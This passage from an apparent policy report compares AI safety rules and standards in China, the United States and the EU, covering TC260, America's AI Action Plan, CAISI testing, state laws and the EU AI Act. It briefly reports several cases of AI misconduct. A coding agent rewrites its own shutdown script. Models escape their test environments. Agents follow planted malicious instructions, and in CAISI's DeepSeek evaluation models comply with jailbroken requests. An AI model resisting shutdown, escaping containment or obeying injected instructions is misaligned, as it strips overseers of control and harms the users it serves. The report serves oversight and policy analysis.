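The 2026 rules on human-like services are far more specific. The regulator and four other agencies issued them in April, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", such as AI companions. Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors, and they need a parent's consent for users under 14. An earlier draft required a person to take over the conversation in crises such as suicidal thoughts. Under the final text, providers must take "necessary intervention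 measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This is easier for companies than the draft requirement but harder to check.

China has no comparable regulation for AI agents, only the guidelines of May 2026 and a proposed compulsory standard. A report by the World Internet Conference (2026) describes TC260's ethics guidelines for AI applications, also from May, as a "principle-based and reference technical document".

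The rule with the most potential to catch a danger early is a set of measures that the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued in April 2026. The measures require universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees, which must review AI projects before they proceed. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. Because the measures cover research, they could catch a dangerous model before anyone offers it to the public. Whether they do will depend on supporting standards for assessing ethical risk, since a committee that knows how to protect patients' data may not know how to judge an AI agent that resists shutdown. So far, CAICT and another institute have only announced plans to write those standards.

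Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, who helped draft one of the proposed AI laws, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that Chinese rules do not require regular red teaming of frontier models and rely mainly on researchers' own ethics and prompt reports to the government. Chinese regulators are willing to set exact limits once they have settled on a harm, as the 5 per cent rule for training data and the age of 14 for AI companions show, but they have not yet set one for a dangerous capability.

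### No revised list and no AI law yet

TC260 has published two newer versions of the framework, but no revised list of standards appears to have come out by early December 2026. Even the first list may never have become final. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closes consultation on draft “Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)* (2025) records nothing after the close of comments in February 2025. WG9's mandate includes proposing a new system of standards, and Concordia AI expected that to be one of the group's first tasks. A new list would show whether TC260 intends to write standards for the behaviour it described in version 3.0.

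China has no comprehensive AI law either. The State Council first announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. On 3 November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission said that work on a comprehensive AI law would speed up, Caixin reported. Three days later the legislature's standing committee adopted laws on subjects including cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities, but People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) does not list an AI law among them.

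Legal scholars have also written their own draft AI laws. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has outlined changes for the fourth version of its model law that would require developers of foundation models to monitor, assess and prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law, who published a draft in 2024, have since called for safety standards for frontier technology and accountability for extreme risks. In April 2026, a group at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law" that would ban uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and leave most of the detail to later regulations.

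In the boldest proposal, Zhou Hui, who leads the Academy of Social Sciences group, wants the State Council to have explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. This would settle what happens after a failure, which the framework leaves open, but officials would still need a test for when to use the power. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive law now. Two state media articles in April 2026 argued that conditions were not ripe for one and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

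## The United States: America's AI Action Plan and the work of NIST

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three days before China released its own plan in Shanghai. Most of it is a list of recommended actions for federal agencies, under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. This section uses the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, where it is titled *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan explicitly discusses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the Shanghai plan never mentions. But its recommendations only have agencies measure the danger, and do not require AI companies to reduce it.

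### From the 2019 standards plan to the 2023 executive order

In August 2019 NIST published a plan for how federal agencies should help write AI standards. The plan listed nine areas that needed standards, including terminology, data, performance testing, risk management and safety. NIST expected industry to lead the work and did not propose limits on what an AI system could do.

Congress passed a law in 2020 directing NIST to write a risk management framework. The result, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, "with their harmful biases managed". It divides an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications might govern by putting a named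 manager in charge, map by working out whom a wrong decision would hurt, measure error rates for different groups of applicants, and manage any problem by retraining or withdrawing the model. The framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001.

NIST added a generative AI profile to its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2024. An unofficial summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* (2026), lists the profile's 12 risks, which include harmful bias, privacy, environmental impacts, false output and information about CBRN weapons. Loss of control is not among the 12 headings. The closest is "human-AI configuration", which mostly concerns people who trust a system too much or become attached to it.

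President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further than either document because it placed duties on companies. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

Computation is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. But it is a rough guide to danger, because better training methods produce the same abilities with less computation. The order also required only reports, so it would not have blocked a model's release, whatever the test results.

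President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office. America's AI Action Plan says the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

### A different meaning of bias

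The action plan tells NIST to revise its framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". It also tells the government to buy large language models only if the developer keeps them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The plan never uses "bias" to mean unfair treatment of groups of people, the meaning it has in ISO's standards and the Chinese documents.

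The two kinds of bias need different tests. Comparing outcomes across groups can reveal algorithmic bias, but to test a chatbot for ideological bias, someone first has to decide what a neutral answer about abortion or immigration would be. A model could pass one test and fail the other, for instance by giving balanced political answers while marking down women's job applications.

NIST could probably revise its framework as instructed and still keep the passage on harmful bias, because testing a loan model for unfair errors does not require terms from diversity programmes. But a federal agency that follows only the action plan would have no reason to run that test.

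*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that Trump signed on the same day, gave the purchasing rule some force. It set out truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as principles for the language models that agencies buy. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor violated these principles, it can charge the vendor for removing the system. Vendors face no comparable penalty if their models turn out to be good at helping with weapons.

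The plan also calls for CAISI to test Chinese frontier models for agreement with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The test is reasonable, given how Chinese chatbots answer questions about Uyghur culture. Both the American purchasing rule and the Chinese content rules make a model's politics a condition of doing business, but the American rule applies only to what the government buys, while the Chinese rules apply to what the public may use.

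### Severe risk as a matter of national security

America's AI Action Plan discusses frontier models near the end, in its part on diplomacy and security. It warns that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and gives cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons as examples. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate frontier systems for these risks in partnership with their developers and with help from agencies that have expertise in weapons and cybersecurity.

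America's AI Action Plan justifies testing American models partly by pointing to foreign adversaries. It argues that because American models are ahead, the dangers found in them show what adversaries will soon have. This is a good reason to test the models even for someone who completely trusts American companies. It also makes the tests a form of intelligence gathering. An official who learns that a model can help design a nerve agent would know what to prepare for, but the plan does not tell that official to do anything about the model.

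The plan's firmest safeguard against a catastrophe is the screening of DNA orders, since someone who wants to build a dangerous virus may have to order genetic material from a company that makes it. The plan calls for every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. It also calls for enforcing this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Suppliers would share data so that a customer rejected by one could not simply go to another.

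Screening has a big advantage over testing models because it works regardless of which model the attacker used, including an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. But the enforceable duty would apply only to institutions with federal funding. A terrorist without that funding wouldn't be bound by it and could look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

The plan says much less about loss of control. Its section on interpretability, control and robustness acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and a hackathon in which academics would test systems for weaknesses. This research would help against loss of control, because it is hard to correct a system that nobody understands, but the plan's stated reason for it is that unpredictable systems are difficult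 to use in defence. The plan mentions "malicious behavior" by AI only in connection with adversaries' systems.

### The five questions put to the plan

The plan has no single clause on safety and ethics standards. Its calls for standards are scattered, and most have a practical purpose:

- national standards in fields such as healthcare, energy and farming, to speed up the use of AI
- quality standards for the scientific data used in training
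- security standards for data centres that handle military and intelligence work
- an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies
- standards for teams that respond when AI systems fail or come under attack

America's AI Action Plan mentions interoperability in a passage on measurement, where it asks a NIST consortium to find "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics". The plan also calls for exporting American standards together with American chips and models, and for diplomats to resist Chinese influence in international standards bodies.

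| Question | Standards passages | Evaluation of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | Mostly unreliable systems, theft and attacks on AI systems | Cyberattacks, CBRN and explosive weapons, security flaws, foreign influence |
| What is the measure? | Reliability and productivity, with methods still to come | National security evaluations, still to be built |
| At what level? | None | None |
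| Who checks? | Mostly the agencies that use the systems | CAISI, with other agencies and the developers |
| What follows a failure? | Nothing specific | Nothing |

The evaluation passage in America's AI Action Plan specifies the harm and who checks for it, which the clauses in China's plans usually do not. Building tests before setting limits is also sensible, since a limit without a reliable test would be arbitrary. The plan even suggests that regulators should, "over time", explore using evaluations when they apply existing law, which could eventually give a bad result some consequence. But little existing law applies to a model that could help make a pathogen and has not yet done so.

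The data centre standards could also help reduce severe risks, although the plan presents them as a way to protect government secrets. They are meant to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments, so a developer that adopted them would make it much harder for someone to steal a dangerous model and strip out its safeguards.

### What CAISI has tested

CAISI is the AI industry's main contact in the federal government for testing and research, and it works through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. NIST said the renegotiated agreements reflect the action plan in its announcement, reprinted by OrangeSlices AI as *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National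 Security Testing*.

The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert. This is important for weapons testing because if an ordinary chatbot refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester learns only that the safeguard worked once, not what information someone could get from the model by bypassing it.

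CAISI's best-known published evaluation, from September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. With a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording requests to get past safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted to divert them from their task. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated many more Chinese government narratives than the American models did.

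The findings on jailbreaks and hijacked agents are useful to any company choosing a model. They are less informative about catastrophic risk, because a model that complies with a malicious request may still be too weak to help much. CAISI's choice of subject also follows the plan closely. A published report on a dangerous ability in an American model would be better evidence of how CAISI treats the companies it depends on for access.

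By November 2026 CAISI was poorly placed to write one. It had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Chris Fall had just become director when the May agreements came out. Direct access to the White House could help testers warn people with the power to act. It also lets political staff hold back results that embarrass an American company or the administration, and outsiders cannot detect this if CAISI publishes nothing.

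Two recent pieces of work are closer to the weapons tests that the plan called for. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that it was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with CAISI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the centre's 24 November request for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much more someone can do with a model's help than without it.

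The invented bioweapons clause in the first section of this report depends on that kind of measurement. Agreed methods would make these measurements more reliable and let laboratories check each other's results, but somebody would still have to decide how much uplift is too much.

### The unfinished framework and the standards for agents

In August 2026, more than a year after the action plan ordered a revision of the risk management framework, NIST's website still listed the revision as in progress. The 2023 text remains in use. In April, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency released a concept note for a profile that is meant to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water services, manage the risks of AI. Infrastructure is a likely target in a catastrophic cyberattack, so the profile could reduce the damage even though it is intended for operators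 rather than model developers.

CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It aims for agents to act securely on behalf of their users and work smoothly with other systems, and it supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. This compatibility with other systems is technical interoperability, for which Roberts and Ziosi found little demand among companies in general. Agents may be an exception, because an agent that books travel has to deal with the systems of airlines, banks and hotels and prove whom it is acting for.

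Identity and permissions would help an investigator find out which agent broke into a computer and who was running it. They would help less against an agent that uses valid permissions to do something its operator never intended. TC260's proposed agent standard in China places a similar emphasis on identity and access but also requires an emergency shutdown.

NIST also continues to define terms and produce performance tests. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft that defines terms for attacks on AI agents and defences against them. The draft is open for comment until 18 December. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes a testing programme that began in July and covers quantum science, genomics and public safety.

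In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to refer to AI as "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI now appears as "CAISSI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but in a federal document it can now refer to any AI system, including a hiring tool. As with *anquan* in Chinese, readers have to judge how serious a danger a document covers from the harm it describes.

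### A secret threshold for cyber capabilities

The White House went beyond the action plan on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on frontier models and cybersecurity. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos had exposed alarming weaknesses in software, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Under the order, security agencies were to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the threshold and count as "covered frontier models".

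A developer that volunteers can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners could then repair their systems before attackers obtain similar tools. An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

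Unlike the action plan, the order has a trigger for frontier models, which suits the danger better than the 2023 computation threshold because it depends on what a model can do. The harm it addresses is a cyberattack, a benchmark measures the capability, a threshold sets the level, and the NSA does the checking. But the order's answer to the fifth question is weak because it rules out any licence or compulsory approval. A developer could decline to take part, or receive an alarming result and release the model anyway. The order also does not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

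The threshold and much of the rest of the voluntary framework are secret. An official said in August that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), but a month later the White House had still not released it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train models to do well on them, and criminals could learn which attacks the government fears most. The reason for keeping the terms of a voluntary agreement with companies secret is less clear.

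In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects to letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide who meets it, because no outside expert can then catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, though early access to a powerful model could be very valuable. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, check the evaluations, and that NIST publish the criteria for partners. Liu accepts that outside review would add some delay, but the centres already have the secure buildings and staff for classified work. The proposal would make the judgments more reliable but would not oblige companies to act on them.

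The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But if an AI agent breaks into a company's computers on its own during a test, prosecutors may struggle to show that anyone intended a crime.

### The accord of September 2026

Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks on frontier models:

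1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to prevent their models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases of models escaping their test environments. This commitment addresses loss of control more directly than anything in the 2025 action plan, and it also applies during training.

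The accord has a weakness similar to that of ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards, so they may yet agree on common limits. But they would be writing the rules for their own products, and the accord has no legal penalty for breaking them. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

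### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three states have imposed binding duties, while the federal government has relied on agreements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure as in the revoked federal order. Its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe as the law defines it.

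Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. The law protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework.

California therefore makes a company's promises legally binding without setting the thresholds itself. This avoids fixing a number that could soon be obsolete, but it also means that a company is easier to catch breaking its promises if they are precise than if they are vague.

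New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The shorter deadline would matter if a model had copied itself onto outside computers, since it could do a lot in 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company the act covers, so publicity may deter companies more than the fine.

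Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits will be less useful if they check only whether a developer followed its own rules, because a company with weak rules could then pass every year.

Even so, these laws define the harm, give the public a document to examine, and penalize breaches, none of which the action plan does. They do not set a common limit on dangerous capabilities or create a government laboratory to test for them. CAISI has the expertise to run such tests but no power to require them.

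### Federal pressure on state rules

America's AI Action Plan tells agencies that fund AI to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate", and to limit funding if the state's rules might make the money less effective. It also asks the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfere with its work. The plan says that the government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It does not explain how to tell which laws meet that description, so a state legislator could not know whether an audit requirement would put a grant at risk.

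Federal pressure on state AI laws has increased since then. An executive order of December 2025 called for a single national policy on AI and set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, and advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. A bipartisan draft bill in June would have set up a federal framework and temporarily suspended certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

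The administration has a point that differing state rules burden developers. A developer releases the same model in every state, so three deadlines for reporting one incident serve little purpose. A national law with a single deadline would be simpler and could be stricter. But if Congress overrode the state laws and replaced them with only voluntary agreements, developers would no longer have their main legal duties on catastrophic risk.

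The Justice Department has so far intervened in court over bias, not catastrophic risk. Pillsbury reports that the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That law concerns the unfair treatment of people, which the action plan does not include in its definition of bias.

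## The European Union: standards for high-risk systems and a code for the largest models

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, covers both a biased hiring tool and a model that could help someone make a pathogen. It addresses these dangers in different chapters, with separate duties and separate documents to supply the detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, according to their capabilities. European standards bodies are writing technical standards for high-risk systems, while developers of the most capable models have a voluntary code of practice.

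The AI Continent Action Plan, which the European Commission published in April 2025, adds little to either the standards or the code. It is mostly about capacity: very large computing centres, better access to data, skills, and wider use of AI in industry. On regulation, the Commission mainly promised to make compliance easier, for example through a service desk that answers companies' questions about the AI Act. The EU had already put its rules on dangerous models into law, so comparing only the action plans would give the wrong impression that Washington, whose plan discusses biological weapons, takes such models more seriously than Brussels does.

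### Ten subjects for standards

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, such as software in a medical device, or if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. The Act sets out in general terms what these systems must achieve, and harmonised standards supply the technical detail. EU product law has worked this way since 1985.

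The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. It replaced that request two years later, after legislators had settled the final text of the Act and the standards bodies had reported long delays. The new request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects. Here is roughly what each could involve for a tool that ranks job applicants:

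| Subject | For a tool that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Work out how the tool could harm applicants, reduce those risks, and test the remedies |
| Data | Check that the training data represent the people who will apply, and look for bias |
| Logging | Record each ranking, so that an investigator can reconstruct it |
| Transparency | Tell employers what the tool does badly |
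| Human oversight | Let a recruiter understand and overrule a ranking |
| Accuracy | Choose a measure of how well the tool ranks people, and declare the result |
| Robustness | Cope with errors and unusual layouts in CVs |
| Cybersecurity | Resist an applicant who hides instructions to the tool in a CV |
| Quality management | Organise the company so that all of this happens, and monitor the tool after sale |
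| Conformity assessment | Check the tool against the rules before sale |

Most of these subjects also appear in the Chinese and American documents, but the Commission tied each one to particular articles of a binding law and told the drafters to include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. Every standard must have an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements and lists any requirement the standard does not cover.

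The request leaves most thresholds open. For accuracy, for instance, it has the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) select the measures and levels, then declare and validate them. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that no standard can fix an accuracy threshold for every high-risk system. It says standards should instead set criteria for choosing a threshold and for showing that it is suitable. This approach is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets an organisation pick its own criteria for acceptable risk, but the provider still chooses the threshold.

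### The committee and the presumption of compliance

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards bodies. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials observe the committee's work. They explain the law to the drafters but do not vote or write the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and how the standards fitted together.

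The committee could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, but the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. According to the Joint Research Centre, international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the people whom AI affects. For example, a hiring tool that rejects older applicants harms them, but the company using it may lose nothing if they never find out.

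A finished standard gains special legal status only after the European Commission confirms that it covers what the law requires and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a system which follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, a set of questions and answers, says that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

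If the provider of the hiring tool followed a cited harmonised standard on data, a regulator that suspects the tool breaks the rules on data has to show that the provider's checks for bias were inadequate. Without a standard to rely on, the provider has to make the full case that its checks were good enough. Providers may still use another method, but most will probably follow the standard because it is safer.

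### Why these standards stop short of catastrophe

The Commission asked for standards that reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights where those risks arise from the design of systems "in view of their intended purpose". If a school bought a system built on a general-purpose model to mark exams, the provider would examine under the standards whether it marks pupils fairly and whether a teacher can correct it. The model's knowledge of chemistry, even if it could help someone make nerve agents, would matter only if it affected the marking. Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only misuse of the exam-marking system, which is classed as high-risk because of how schools use it.

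Basing standards on a system's intended use suits these harms, because an error rate of 2 per cent might be tolerable in a system that recommends films but not in one that reads X-rays. A standard that ignored the use would be too strict for the first or too lax for the second. The approach works poorly for general-purpose models, because their most dangerous use may be one the developer never planned.

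Two of the ten subjects, cybersecurity and human oversight, might look like exceptions. The cybersecurity standard will help protect AI systems from attackers, but it does not deal with attacks carried out by AI systems. The human oversight standard is more relevant to loss of control. The Joint Research Centre expects it to cover how people can override a system's outputs and to include tests of whether the oversight works. Those tests could be useful to a developer whose agent resists shutdown, but the oversight requirement applies only to high-risk systems, and a coding agent does not count as high-risk merely because it is powerful.

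The request also excludes the Act's duties on general-purpose models. The Joint Research Centre wants the standards to work for high-risk systems that contain such models, which would cover the exam marker but not the model inside it.

### One finished standard and a later deadline

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the extended one of 31 August 2025. In July 2026 they adopted their first standard for the Act, EN 18286, on quality management systems. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Parliament's briefing reported that the other standards were still in development a week later.

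CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as applying to AI providers in any sector. It is a management-system standard, so the company with the hiring tool can now use it to gain a presumption of conformity on quality management, but it must still prove by other means that its training data meets the Act's requirements on bias.

The lack of standards was one of the main arguments for the "digital omnibus" on AI, an amending law that postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, did so on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), says delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

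| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for the largest models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As a result, the half of the Act with a finished standard is not yet in force, and the half without any standards is.

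According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the omnibus also added new prohibited practices, gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, and extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This extension solves a practical problem, because a provider can hardly tell whether its tool marks down applicants from an ethnic minority without data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law tightly restricts.

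Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismissed the changes as more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes only give Brussels more time. Those who favour the Act's rules can also object to the delay, since job applicants must wait sixteen months longer for its protection. The delay is defensible if the standards arrive, because without them companies would have to guess what the law requires. But a little over a year before the new deadline, standards on nine subjects had yet to appear. The Commission's 2025 request for standards is also due to expire on 28 February 2027, so it will probably need another extension.

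### Systemic risk and the computation threshold

For general-purpose models, the Act's central concept is "systemic risk". This is a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant effect on the EU market because a model reaches many people or could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. The definition is broader than catastrophic risk, since it would cover an attack with an engineered virus but could also cover widespread discrimination.

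Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers often estimate the figure by multiplying three numbers: six, the model's parameters (the values it adjusts in training), and the tokens (words or pieces of words) it learns from. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

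6 × (100 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (10 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>

This model is below the threshold. Doubling either the parameters, from 100 billion to 200 billion, or the amount of training text, while keeping the other the same, gives 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and puts it above.

The European threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers more models. Computation is just as rough a guide to danger here, but the Act partly allows for this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it. A developer whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission, but can argue that the model does not present systemic risks.

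Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act states these duties in a few lines, so a developer that wants to know which tests to run has to look in the code of practice.

### What the code asks of a developer

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out in July 2025. According to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm AKD, the code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models present systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier.

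A developer must always assess four risks, according to CSET, the Georgetown centre that translated several of the Chinese documents:

- CBRN threats;
- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. No Chinese or American federal document discussed so far requires a company to assess all three of CBRN threats, cyber threats and loss of control.

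The developer first writes a safety and security framework describing how it will keep systemic risks at an acceptable level. For each model, it then identifies risks, estimates how likely and how severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The code also calls for methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk (European Commission, 2025). This helps keep the code current, because a bioweapons test that was adequate in 2025 is no longer enough once evaluators have a better one.

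Before putting a model on the market, a developer sends the AI Office a report on the risks it found and its safeguards. It must also report serious incidents. According to BCLP, another law firm, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California normally allows 15 days for incident reports.

TC260's framework describes the behaviour of the coding agent that rewrites its own shutdown script, but it doesn't require anyone to look for it. A developer that follows the EU code has to assess loss of control, justify its conclusion and show the AI Office its reasoning before release. But the report is due when a model goes on the market, so if the developer uses the agent only inside the company, the AI Office might not hear about the problem until something has gone wrong.

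The code also covers who inside a company is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four responsibilities that a developer must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people who hold them need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Management-system standards contain similar requirements, but here the requirement supports a duty to assess particular dangers.

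### Who signed, and when enforcement began

Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The European Commission's list of signatories also includes Anthropic but none of the leading Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers catastrophic risk, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

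Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to find its own way of proving that it does.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them. Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

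By November the Commission had begun to use its powers, though only to request information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many had happened, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

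### The five questions put to both halves

| Question | Standards for high-risk systems | Code for the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights in particular uses | CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and other systemic risks |
| What is the measure? | Likelihood and severity of harm, plus accuracy and other metrics that the provider selects | State-of-the-art model evaluations, plus likelihood and severity |
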